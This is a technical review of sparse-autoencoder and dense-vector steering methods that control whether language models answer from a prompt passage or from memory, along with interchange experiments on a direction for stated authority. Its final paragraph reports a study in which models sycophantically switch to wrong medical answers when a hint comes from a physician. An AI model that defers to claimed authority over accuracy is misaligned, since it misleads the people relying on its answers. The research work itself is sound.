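To steer with a dense vector, one must choose a layer, token and strength. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features add the choice of which features to change, and most of the SAEs in these experiments have 131,072 features in each layer. SpARE ranks features by how well their activations predict whether the model will answer from its prompt or from memory, and picks the top ones. Key Path Identification, a later method, starts from the same ranking but then steers individual features to see what each one does.

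### Ranking features by mutual information

Zhao and colleagues build SpARE from each SAE feature's average strength at the last token in their two groups of conflict prompts. The average is $\bar z_C$ for the prompts that the model answered from context and $\bar z_M$ for those it answered from memory.

To find the features that go with the source of the answer, the researchers calculate the mutual information between each feature's strength, $Z_i$, and the model's choice, $Y$, which is either $C$ or $M$:

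$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{y} P(y)\sum_{z} P(z\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{P(z\mid y)}{P(z)}$$

Here $P(z)$ is how often the feature has strength $z$, and $P(z\mid y)$ is how often it has that strength when the model makes choice $y$. Mutual information is zero if the feature's strength doesn't help predict which source the model used. If the two choices are equally common, the maximum is 1 bit, which means the choice can always be identified from the strength.

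Suppose each group has 100 prompts, and a feature is active on 80 of the context prompts and 20 of the memory prompts. If the feature is simply on or off, the formula gives

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A feature that is active on 50 prompts in each group scores zero. Real activation strengths are continuous, so the researchers estimate the score with standard software.

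A feature with the opposite pattern, active on 20 context prompts and 80 memory prompts, would also score 0.28 bits. To tell the two kinds apart, SpARE compares each selected feature's average activation when the model answers from context with its average when the model answers from memory. It labels the feature a context feature if the first average is higher and a memory feature if the second is higher.

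In each layer, SpARE keeps the highest-ranked features until they account for a fixed share of the layer's total mutual information. Zhao and colleagues chose shares of 7 percent for Llama3-8B, 6 percent for Llama2-7B and 1 percent for Gemma2-9B. Their published list for Gemma has about 400 features across six layers, or about 0.05 percent of the features in those layers. Roughly 240 are for context and 160 for memory. The method needs little data. Results improved up to about 128 prompts and changed little after that.

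### One edit with three features

SpARE next builds two target patterns. In the context pattern, $z_C$, each context feature is set to its average strength from $\bar z_C$, and every other feature is set to zero. The memory pattern, $z_M$, is built the same way for the memory features.

To steer a prompt toward memory, SpARE compares the prompt's own strengths, $z$, with both patterns. It works out how much of each context feature to remove and how much of each memory feature to add:

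$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\, z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i,\, 0)$$

The first formula never removes more of a feature than the prompt has. The second raises a feature only as far as its target, and adds nothing if the feature has already reached it. To steer toward context, SpARE swaps $z_C$ and $z_M$.

Suppose a dictionary has only three features. Feature 1 is associated with answers from the prompt, feature 2 is associated with answers from memory, and feature 3 is active when the answer is a place. SpARE has selected the first two. Prompt A has a passage that gives London as the capital of France, and the model is about to answer "London". On prompt B, the model is already about to answer from memory.

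| Invented strengths | Feature 1 (context) | Feature 2 (memory) | Feature 3 (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context pattern $z_C$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory pattern $z_M$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt A, before | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt A, change | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| Prompt A, after | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt B, before | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Prompt B, change | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B, after | 0 | 3.5 | 2 |

Prompt A changes a lot and prompt B hardly changes. A fixed vector would have made the same change to both.

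The SAE decoder, $g$, then turns the two lists of strengths back into vectors, and SpARE adds the result to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\big(-g(z^-) + g(z^+)\big) = h + \alpha\sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\,f_i$$

The decoder's constant offset appears in both terms and cancels, leaving only the feature vectors, $f_i$. For prompt A at a strength of 1, the edit is $-4f_1 + 2f_2$.

The limits on removing and adding hold exactly only at a strength of 1, and Zhao and colleagues chose strengths between 1.8 and 3. At a strength of 2, the edit to prompt A subtracts 8 units of feature 1, even though the prompt has only 5. At these strengths, the two formulas adjust the size of the edit to the prompt, but they don't keep each feature within its normal range.

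### Why SpARE keeps the original activation

Accuracy fell to nearly zero when Zhao and colleagues edited features in a more obvious way, by changing their strengths and using the decoder to rebuild the whole activation. Replacing $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat h$, discards everything the dictionary did not capture, and some of that information is apparently essential for answering the question.

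Adding the missing part back solves the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this when they set a single feature to a chosen strength. They compute the reconstruction error, $h - g(z)$, before the edit and add it to the decoder's output afterwards. If $z'$ is the edited list of strengths,

$$g(z') + \big(h - g(z)\big) = h + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\,f_i$$

The right-hand side is the original activation plus the changes to the edited features. At a strength of 1, this edit is the same as SpARE's. SpARE's version also allows strengths above 1, but a rebuilt activation would not, because the SAE's definition requires every strength in the list to be zero or more.

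### Results on NQ-Swap and MacNoise

Zhao and colleagues edited four consecutive layers in each Llama model and six layers in Gemma. For comparison, they used a dense vector, ActAdd, which is the difference between the average activations of the same two groups of prompts. The table gives exact match with the wanted answer, in percent:

| Model and test set | Memory, unsteered | Memory, ActAdd | Memory, SpARE | Context, unsteered | Context, ActAdd | Context, SpARE |
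|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, NQ-Swap | 26.6 | 37.9 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 51.9 | 77.7 |
| Llama2-7B, NQ-Swap | 22.2 | 31.4 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 69.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, NQ-Swap | 26.3 | 27.7 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama3-8B, MacNoise | 19.0 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama2-7B, MacNoise | 22.4 | 27.5 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, MacNoise | 17.1 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 88.0 |

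SpARE beats ActAdd by 5 to 16 percentage points when steering toward memory and by 18 to 28 points when steering toward context. It also depends less on which worked examples are in the prompt. Across five sets of examples, ActAdd's score for steering Llama3-8B toward memory on NQ-Swap had a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 1.3 for SpARE. With SpARE, the models still give the answer from memory less than half the time in every row, even though they can answer these questions without a passage.

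The gap between SpARE and ActAdd comes only partly from the features. SpARE adjusts its edit to each prompt, while ActAdd adds the same vector every time. SpARE also edits several layers, while the researchers tried ActAdd at different layers and reported the best result. A dense vector with the same advantages might close part of the gap.

### Taking SpARE apart

Zhao and colleagues tested three reduced versions of SpARE on NQ-Swap. The first subtracts one full pattern and adds the other, regardless of how strongly the prompt activates each feature, and it scored close to the unsteered model. The second only removes features and scored zero both when steering toward the prompt's answer and when steering toward the answer from memory. The third only adds features and did worse than no steering.

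Without adjusting to the prompt, SpARE is a fixed vector like ActAdd, but it has almost no effect, whereas ActAdd raised Llama3-8B's answers from memory by 11 points. Choosing a few hundred features is therefore not enough to make a good steering vector. Much of SpARE's success seems to depend on measuring how strong each feature already is and changing it accordingly. However, the fixed version makes larger changes on most prompts, so it might have done better at another strength.

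The removal-only version of SpARE scored zero, which the researchers take as evidence that SpARE removes the features behind the original behaviour. But a model that has lost the ability to answer would also score zero. If the edit had removed only a preference for the context, the model should sometimes have answered from memory, and it never did.

They also applied the full edit to Llama3-8B in layer 15 only, to see how it changes later computation. Steering toward memory immediately made their classifier for knowledge conflicts less accurate, because the activations became more like those from prompts whose passages agree with memory. Steering toward context made it more accurate. SpARE may therefore steer toward memory partly by weakening the model's representation of the conflict, rather than by settling the conflict in favor of memory.

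When Llama3-8B answers from context without steering, a few large values dominate its residual stream from layer 19 onward, more than when it answers from memory. Steering toward context with SpARE also produced this pattern in the same layers. This makes it less likely that SpARE produces the contextual answer in an entirely artificial way, though the pattern could be a result of the model settling on that answer rather than part of how it chooses.

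### Single features that beat the whole set

SpARE treats its selected features as a group, whereas Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered features one at a time in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They took 200 validation prompts on which Gemma-2-9B had ignored the passage and counted how many answers changed to match the passage when they steered each feature.

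Most features in layers 30 and 31 had little effect, but a few switched more answers than all the selected features together. In layer 30, the most effective feature ranked fairly low by mutual information, below several features that did almost nothing, so a method that relies on that ranking has to include many weak features before it reaches the best one.

The researchers also steered single features much more strongly than SpARE steers its features. In Gemma, they added a single feature's vector at twice the largest strength recorded for that feature. SpARE aims for each feature's average strength, which is usually far lower, before multiplying by 3. The experiment shows that one well-chosen feature at high strength can beat SpARE's mixture, but the other features might also have had more effect at higher strength.

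### Finding features that other features activate

Zhang and colleagues explain the weak features as by-products. A feature in an early layer might activate one feature that changes the answer and several that don't. All of them would then be active when the model answers from context, so all would have high mutual information with its choice. Key Path Identification tries to tell them apart by finding out which features activate which others. In Gemma, it works as follows:

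1. In each of layers 18 to 36, take the 10 features with the highest mutual information among those that are stronger when the model answers from context.
2. Steer each feature alone on 10 prompts. In its own layer and every later one, record the five features whose strength rises most.
3. Draw an arrow from the steered feature to each of those five that is also a candidate from step 1.
4. Rank the candidates by the number of arrows pointing to them.
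5. Steer each top-ranked feature alone on 200 prompts. The layer with the most effective one becomes the key layer.
6. Steer the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it, all at once, with a strength tuned on validation prompts.

The rise in step 2 is an average over the set of prompts, $D$:

$$\bar\Delta_{u\to v} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(a_v^{(u)}(x) - a_v(x)\big)$$

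$a_v(x)$ is the normal strength of feature $v$ on prompt $x$, and $a_v^{(u)}(x)$ is its strength when the researchers steer feature $u$. Building the graph for Gemma took just under four hours on one A100 graphics processor.

Suppose there are four candidates: A in layer 24, B in layer 26, and C and D in layer 28. Steering A raises B and C, steering B raises C, and D neither raises nor responds to the others. C has two incoming arrows, B has one, and A and D have none. The method would therefore rank C first and tie A with D for last, even though A activates two other features and D activates none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with few incoming arrows may still work by activating useful features in later layers.

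The arrows don't always represent a computation by the model, either. Adding a feature's vector can raise another feature in the same layer because the two vectors overlap. The vector also stays in the residual stream, where it can raise features with similar vectors in later layers. For one key feature in layer 28, the researchers found features with very similar vectors in neighbouring layers. Adding the layer-28 feature's vector a few layers earlier worked about as well as adding it in layer 28. Parts of a "key path" may therefore be the same direction under different feature numbers, which would make the method closer to repeated steering with one vector than its name suggests.

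The features seem to make the model attend to the relevant part of the passage. Steering a key feature in Gemma increased attention to the contextual answer in most heads of a later layer. A feature with high mutual information but little steering effect produced smaller increases and reduced attention in more heads.

### Results for Key Path Identification

The final selections have between 8 and 15 features, depending on the model and test set. The method only adds features and only steers toward context. Zhang and colleagues tested it on prompts where the unsteered model had ignored the passage, so the scores measure how many of those answers it can switch. They are not comparable with SpARE's scores in the earlier table, which include prompts that the model already answered from context. A second language model judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it accepted:

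| Model and test set | Unsteered | SpARE | Key Path Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.3 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 0.7 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 2.3 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MacNoise | 2.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 2.5 | 43.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 1.4 | 56.7 | 66.8 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18 percent over SpARE. The average rises by 10 percentage points, from 56.7 to 66.8. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise. Without that result, the average gain is 5.6 points.

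Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score in that row to a poor choice of layers. In Gemma, SpARE edits layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, but the key layer turned out to be 28. Key Path Identification draws its features from layers 23 to 28. On MacNoise, it steers eight features, three of them in layers that SpARE also edits. All three appear in the list of context features that Zhao and colleagues published. The other five are in layers 26 to 28, which SpARE skips. On NQ-Swap, Key Path Identification steers eleven features. Six appear in that list, and the other five are in layers that SpARE skips.

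In the layers that both methods use in Gemma, Key Path Identification found no features that mutual information had missed. Its advantage in Gemma must therefore come from dropping the other features, editing the remaining ones more strongly, or using better layers. The published comparison can't separate these explanations. Running SpARE in layers 23 to 28 would show how much the layers matter.

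It is also unclear how much the graph contributes. The researchers use the individual steering tests to pick the key layer and to help decide how many features to keep. Keeping the 10 features that switched the most answers might work just as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. In Gemma, the eight selected features together did switch more answers than any one of them alone.

Key Path Identification succeeds by only adding features, although SpARE's addition-only version failed, probably because Key Path Identification adds larger amounts. For example, one of its layer-28 features has a maximum strength of about 60, and the method adds about 54 times that feature's vector on every prompt. SpARE only raises features toward their averages. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing features and found it less effective and harder to control.

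### How well correlation predicts the effect of an edit

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four methods of ranking features, including SpARE's, by steering Gemma2-2B and Llama2-7B toward context on NQ-Swap, using one layer. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly at first, but with every ranking it eventually levelled off or fell.

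They then kept the top 50 features and filled the other 50 places at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. In 32 attempts, some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance, especially if features at those ranks are about equally useful. In that case, their exact order by mutual information is of very little use in choosing among them.

Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one concept with several similar features. Some of these may rank highly while others rank too low for selection. They therefore take the highest-ranked features and add others with similar vectors. This raised SpARE's success rate from 69.7 to 71.3 percent in Llama2-7B and from 59.8 to 60.1 percent in Gemma2-2B. Both gains are small, and the second is well within the variation between runs.

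Zhang and colleagues think that SpARE includes too many useless features, while Liu and colleagues think that it leaves out useful ones. Both can be true, because mutual information measures how well a feature predicts the model's choice, not the effect of changing the feature. Only features that help cause the choice are worth editing, but a feature can also predict the choice because the choice activates it or because the questions in the two groups differ.

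Mutual information is still useful for narrowing 131,072 features down to a few hundred. SpARE works well using mutual information alone, and Key Path Identification takes all its candidates from the same ranking. But testing each candidate's effect takes little compute once the list is short, and the results for single features suggest it is worth doing.

Work on other kinds of steering supports adding such a test. On AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their answers, SAE features originally did worse than several simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen found better steering features in the same dictionaries by changing how they selected them. They matched features in Gemma 2 to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, so that a feature for baseball, for example, had to be active on posts tagged "baseball" and inactive on others. They then kept only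 the features that scored high on a measure of how strongly they affect the model's output. With these features, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting.

### Dependence on the SAE

Selection methods can only find features that the SAE has learned. SpARE's settings also depend on how the SAE was trained. For Gemma, whose SAE features are active much more rarely, Zhao and colleagues kept a far smaller share of the mutual information than for the Llama models.

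Zhang and colleagues point to SAE quality to explain their weakest results, on NQ-Swap with Llama-3.1-8B. Key Path Identification reached only 50.7 percent there, and individual features were also less effective than on MacNoise. But they used the same SAEs for both test sets, so poor SAEs can't fully explain why one set was harder than the other. The features may suit MacNoise's passages better. Only 3 of the 10 features selected for this model on MacNoise were also selected on NQ-Swap, compared with 6 of 8 for Gemma and 6 of 10 for Llama-3-8B.

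A bigger practical obstacle is that most models don't have suitable SAEs. Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama2-7B on 10 billion tokens. Each layer took about 300 hours on an A100 processor, so the four layers they edited would have taken about 1,200 hours. They didn't try the model's other layers because no public SAEs existed for them. Computing a dense vector only requires running the model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts.

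Key Path Identification needs even more SAEs, because it follows features across many consecutive layers. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable SAEs for models with 70 billion parameters or more, because public collections for those models cover only a few layers. Training a full set for such a model would be very expensive. An organization that already has SAEs for other purposes could use them at little extra cost, but it would rarely make sense to train them just to control whether a model uses its prompt.

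### Are features more precise than dense vectors?

Zhao and colleagues argue that SAE features let an experimenter change only what matters. If so, SpARE should control whether the model answers from its prompt or from memory better than a dense vector does, and disturb the model less when no change is needed.

The evidence is mixed on whether SpARE gives better control than dense vectors. It clearly beats ActAdd in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SpARE scores 69.7 percent against a dense vector's 63.6 in Llama2-7B, but 59.8 against 60.3 in Gemma2-2B. Lou and colleagues compared SpARE with their dense vector in four models, on two test sets and in both steering directions. The dense vector scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and its average over all 16 was 1.8 points higher. They don't give details of the SAEs they used, which matters most for Qwen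 and Mistral, two models that Zhao and colleagues' paper didn't include.

Differences in the prompts being contrasted may explain much of this disagreement. ActAdd is built from the same sorted prompts as SpARE, so it has to separate two groups of prompts that all contain a passage conflicting with the model's memory. Lou and colleagues contrast prompts with and without a passage, so their vector can also work by changing the model's general sensitivity to context. A dense vector from that contrast can match or beat SAE features, which suggests that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice between SAE features and dense vectors.

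SpARE does better on the second test, in which Zhao and colleagues steered models toward the source the models were already using. It preserved more of the original answers than the other activation edits did. But this would happen even without especially precise features, as in the worked example with prompt B. If the context features are already weak and the memory features already strong, SpARE changes almost nothing. Setting a coordinate, as Minder and colleagues do, also makes a smaller change when the activation is already close to the target. A fairer test would compare SpARE with a dense method that adjusts to the prompt in the same way.

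Editing even one feature affects others. Llama3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and its SAE has 131,072 vectors, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. In the worked example, suppose $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0, 1)$ and $f_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The edit to prompt A is $-4f_1 + 2f_2 = (-4, 2)$. This changes the activation's coordinate along $f_3$ by $0.6 \times (-4) + 0.8 \times 2 = -0.8$, although SpARE didn't select feature 3. Across a few hundred features in six layers, such changes could add up. That may be one reason why, on prompts without a conflict, steering 8 to 15 features does less damage than steering hundreds.

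The claim of precision also depends on the selected features representing the choice of source. Zhao and colleagues list Gemma's features by number but don't say what each one represents. Some features selected for a different task had labels that seem unrelated to it. When Liu and colleagues chose features to make Gemma2-2B less toxic, by comparing average strengths, two of the top five had labels about anger and vulgar language. The other three had labels about creativity in art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results.

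## Testing whether the model itself uses the direction

Researchers can make three claims about a direction in a model's activations: the coordinate along it predicts whether the model will answer from its prompt or from memory, pushing the coordinate changes the answer, and the unedited model relies on the direction. The third claim means that ordinary differences in the coordinate from one prompt to another help determine which source the answer comes from. The first two claims don't establish the third, even together. The coordinate could reflect the choice of source without influencing it, and pushing it could change the answer through a mechanism that the unedited model doesn't use.

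Whether the model uses the direction matters to anyone who wants to explain or monitor its choice between the prompt and memory. If the model doesn't use it, the choice may change while the coordinate along the direction stays the same.

### Why prediction is not enough

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. They found no correlation between how accurately a classifier could read a property from the activations and how much the predictions depended on that property.

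How well a classifier can read information from activations may not match how much those activations affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, copying the activations for the objects from another image changed the model's answer, although a classifier could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a classifier could read the count from these activations, but copying them no longer changed the answer.

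*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a Qwen model on a safety task. A classifier reading the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The model's own outputs were far less accurate. Steering with sparse autoencoder features corrected none of its errors, although 3,695 features were associated with hazards. Another steering method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct detections wrong.

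The correlation that Minder and colleagues found between performance and separation along their direction is evidence of prediction, so it has the same weakness.

### Why steering is not enough

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that adding a difference in means almost never gives an activation that a prompt could produce. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and randomly initialized weights. Prompts of limited length can produce only a finite set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation will almost certainly miss all of them. Even a shift too small to affect the answer would almost certainly miss them, so judging whether steering resembles normal computation also requires knowing how far it moves the activation.

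Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this for function vectors. These are averages of attention outputs on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Adding the vector while the model processes a prompt with scrambled examples can make it do the task anyway. For comparison, the researchers copied activations from a correct prompt into the scrambled one, in the steered layer and every later layer. The effects below are percentages of the improvement from this copying.

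| Measurement | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the natural change in activation (median) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of the steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of the vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying the correct activation in one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The steering vectors worked only at 77 and 26 times the size of the natural change, so they can't have worked by recreating the model's normal activation in that layer. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, worked at least as well.

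Function vectors select a task rather than a source. But the same concern applies to the control that Minder and colleagues built, which sets a coordinate well outside its normal range.

Shih and colleagues also found a case where a model does compute from an edited value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of one part of the state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit wasn't just pushing the model toward a fixed answer.

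The choice between prompt and memory has no exact rule of this kind to check against. Another way to test whether the model relies on the direction is to keep the edits within the range of values the model produces by itself.

### The same false claim with high and low authority

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, by Shih, Winnicki and Arianna Cao, takes this approach. Each pair of prompts contains the same false claim, such as that grass is purple, described as "definitely" true in one prompt and as an "unverified rumor" in the other. The researchers compare the model's scores for 12 possible colours.

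The prompts in each pair differ only in wording, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the contextual answer to 90 percent of the high-authority prompts and 14 percent of the low-authority ones.

The direction comes from true claims, but the coordinate along it separated context-based answers from memory-based answers on false claims, which supports the claim about prediction.

Steering supports the claim about control. Adding the vector in layer 21 at a strength of 4 raised contextual answers to the low-authority prompts from 14 to 76 percent. Subtracting it at a strength of 3 lowered contextual answers to the high-authority prompts from 90 to 6 percent. A random vector of the same length had a smaller effect. In 76 percent of the examples, the score rose most for the colour stated in the prompt, so the vector wasn't just raising the score of one particular colour.

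But a strength of 1 would add the average difference that authority makes to the activation in that layer, at least for true claims. These edits are three or four times as large, so they don't show whether differences of normal size affect the answer.

### Swapping coordinates between prompts

The interchange test copies a coordinate from one prompt in a pair to the other. Let $s$ be the authority direction with length one, and let $z_H$ and $z_L$ be the coordinates on the high- and low-authority prompts. To give the low-authority prompt the other's coordinate, the researchers compute

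$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

Suppose the coordinate is 5 for the prompt in which the grass is "definitely" purple and 2 for the prompt in which this is a rumor. The edit adds $3s$ to the activation for the rumor prompt, and the reverse edit subtracts $3s$ from the activation for the "definitely" prompt. All the copied values come from unedited runs.

Minder and colleagues used the same formula to train their direction, so training favored directions that made the swap work. Here the researchers fix the direction before they swap anything. They swap coordinates in eight layers during the same run (every second layer from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama) because swapping in only one layer has a smaller effect.

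They measure the result as gap closure:

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

Here $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of contextual answers on the unedited high- and low-authority prompts. After the swap, the share is $p_{L\leftarrow H}$ on the low-authority prompts and $p_{H\leftarrow L}$ on the high-authority prompts.

Suppose the model gives the contextual answer to 90 percent of high-authority prompts and 10 percent of low-authority ones, a gap of 80 points. After the swap, the shares are 60 and 35 percent, a gap of 25 points. The high-authority share has fallen by 30 points and the low-authority share has risen by 25, so gap closure is 55/80, or 69 percent.

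A gap closure of 100 percent means that the two groups now behave alike. If the coordinate carried the whole effect of authority, the groups would trade places, with shares of 10 and 90 percent and a gap closure of 200 percent. A score of 69 percent therefore means that each swap covers, on average, only about a third of the distance between the two conditions.

### Could the swap use a dormant pathway?

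An interchange, like any edit along a direction, could work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. Patching a trained direction in one MLP layer removed 47 percent of the model's preference for the right name, but copying the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened it.

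A difference in means should be less vulnerable than a trained direction. In the earlier two-number example, the activations are $(1, 0)$ under one instruction and $(-1, 0)$ under the other, and only the dormant second number can affect the answer. The difference in means points along the first number, so swapping along it would correctly have no effect. In general, a pathway with the same average activity in both conditions adds nothing to the difference. The authority direction is only partly protected, because the researchers compute it from true claims and use it on false ones.

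Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such effects reflect how a network spreads information across its activations and should not be called illusions. They also show that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a correct answer. Their example is a toy network that copies its input through one unit. Removing the part of that unit's direction that later computation does not use leaves only 20 percent of the direction's effect, so the test would label the unit illusory.

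Wu and colleagues argue that interchanges are informative because they use variation that real inputs produce. The coordinates in the authority experiment come from real prompts, but the combinations may not. Real prompts may never produce an activation that keeps the coordinate of a confident claim through eight layers while everything else comes from a rumor.

### How much of the authority effect passes through the direction

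Swapping the authority coordinates closed part of the gap in all three models where *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* ran the test:

| Model | Gap closure | 95% confidence interval | Average share of the gap covered by each swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61–75% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48–64% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25–37% | 15% |

Swaps along random directions closed almost none of the gap. But random directions are a weak control, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that vary a lot. The researchers therefore built stricter controls that follow the model's natural variation but exclude the authority direction.

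In Qwen, the best control had about a seventh of the authority direction's effect. In the other two models, the gap depended on the type of control. The authority direction was 2.9 times as effective as the best control of one type in Llama and 2.2 times as effective in OLMo. Compared with the best control of another type, it was only 1.2 times as effective in Llama and barely better in OLMo. The experiment is good evidence that Qwen uses the direction when it responds to stated authority, but weaker evidence for Llama and OLMo.

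Something other than this direction must produce the rest of the authority effect. To look for it in Qwen, the researchers added up to three more directions in each layer, computed from the false claims, and tested the result on 24 new subjects. One direction closed 65 percent of the gap, two closed 138 percent, and four closed 167 percent. The 65 percent is close to the original 68 percent, so that finding doesn't depend on the particular subjects.

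The added directions are harder to interpret. When the researchers shuffled the high and low labels before computing the directions, the resulting sets of two did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 shuffles, and the sets of four did at least as well as the real four in 66. Copying more coordinates brings over more of the other prompt's activation, so the effect can grow even if none of the added directions specifically represents authority. The experiment shows that one direction doesn't account for the whole effect, but it doesn't identify what accounts for the rest.

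### Directions and coordinates from another task

If one direction handled stated authority for every kind of question, a direction computed from colours should also work on other facts. To test this, the researchers built a second task about what objects are made of, with 12 materials as the possible answers. Qwen knew 98.8 percent of these facts, and stated authority changed how often it answered from the context by 56 percentage points.

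| Questions tested | Direction computed from | Coordinates copied from | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | Colours | 74% |
| Colours | Materials | Colours | 21% |
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57% |
| Materials | Colours | Materials | 9% |
| Materials | Materials | Colours | 68% |

The 74 percent for colours and the 68 percent above come from separate runs. In each task, the direction computed from the other task was much less effective. On materials, the colour direction did little better than the best control, which closed 4 percent of the gap.

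The last row looks like evidence that the two tasks share something after all. Coordinates from colour prompts worked well on material questions, as long as the researchers inserted them along the material direction. The researchers first rescaled the coordinates to fit the range of the new task, but this was unnecessary, since unscaled coordinates closed 76 percent of the gap. When the researchers broke the link between the coordinates and the authority of their source prompts, the coordinates closed only 8 percent.

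This test transfers only one number per layer between the tasks, and that number may only need to be high or low. Replacing the individual coordinates with the average for high- or low-authority colour prompts closed 70 percent of the gap, and using averages from the material prompts closed 77 percent. This shows that high authority has roughly the same value along both directions, as does low authority. The directions themselves could still differ, and the 9 percent result suggests that they largely do.

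Even this effect was incomplete. Without editing, the contextual answer had an average probability of 60 percent on high-authority material prompts and 3 percent on low-authority ones. Inserting the rescaled colour coordinates changed these averages to 35 and 17 percent, so the contextual answer was still more likely in prompts with "definitely" than in those with rumors.

### Authority the model represents but barely uses

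A third experiment tested whether a direction found on questions about states also worked on questions about countries, and the reverse. The direction from each set distinguished high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 99.5 percent in every layer. But swapping coordinates along it in a single layer barely affected the answers. The largest effect in any of Qwen's 28 layers was 0.014 from states to countries and 0.038 from countries to states. By comparison, authority itself changed the rate of contextual answers by 45 and 49 points.

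This comparison isn't decisive, because it swapped the direction at only one layer, while the successful swaps in the colour task covered eight. The direction may be irrelevant to the new questions, or one layer may be too few to have an effect. The researchers leave open what swaps at several layers would do here.

In a part of the same experiment that didn't depend on swaps, the researchers added redundant sentences to the prompts. These stated that each entity was itself and told the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. The effect of authority fell from 45 to 12 points for countries and from 49 to 7 for states, but a classifier could still read a claim's authority almost perfectly. Irrelevant padding reduced the effect in a similar way. The model can therefore keep representing how authoritative a claim sounds even after that authority has lost most of its influence on the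 answer.

### One switch or several influences

These results count against the idea that one direction controls the choice between prompt and memory for every task. Lou and colleagues likewise describe their vector as a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism. Work on function vectors also suggests that directions can be specific to a setting. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026) found that vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, even though each vector caused the model to perform the task.

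A shared switch could still exist later in the computation. The model might represent authority along different directions for colours and materials, then use both signals in one place to select the source. One could test this by swapping the coordinates of high- and low-authority prompts along Minder and colleagues' direction. If this closed the authority gap for several tasks, authority would probably be acting through that direction.

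Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue against any general direction for trusting a source. They gave three models medical questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy on questions the models otherwise answered correctly fell to between 15 and 34 percent. The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect. Adding the activation change that the physician's hint caused on a particular question reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the switched answers. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced 7 percent or less, no better than a random vector.

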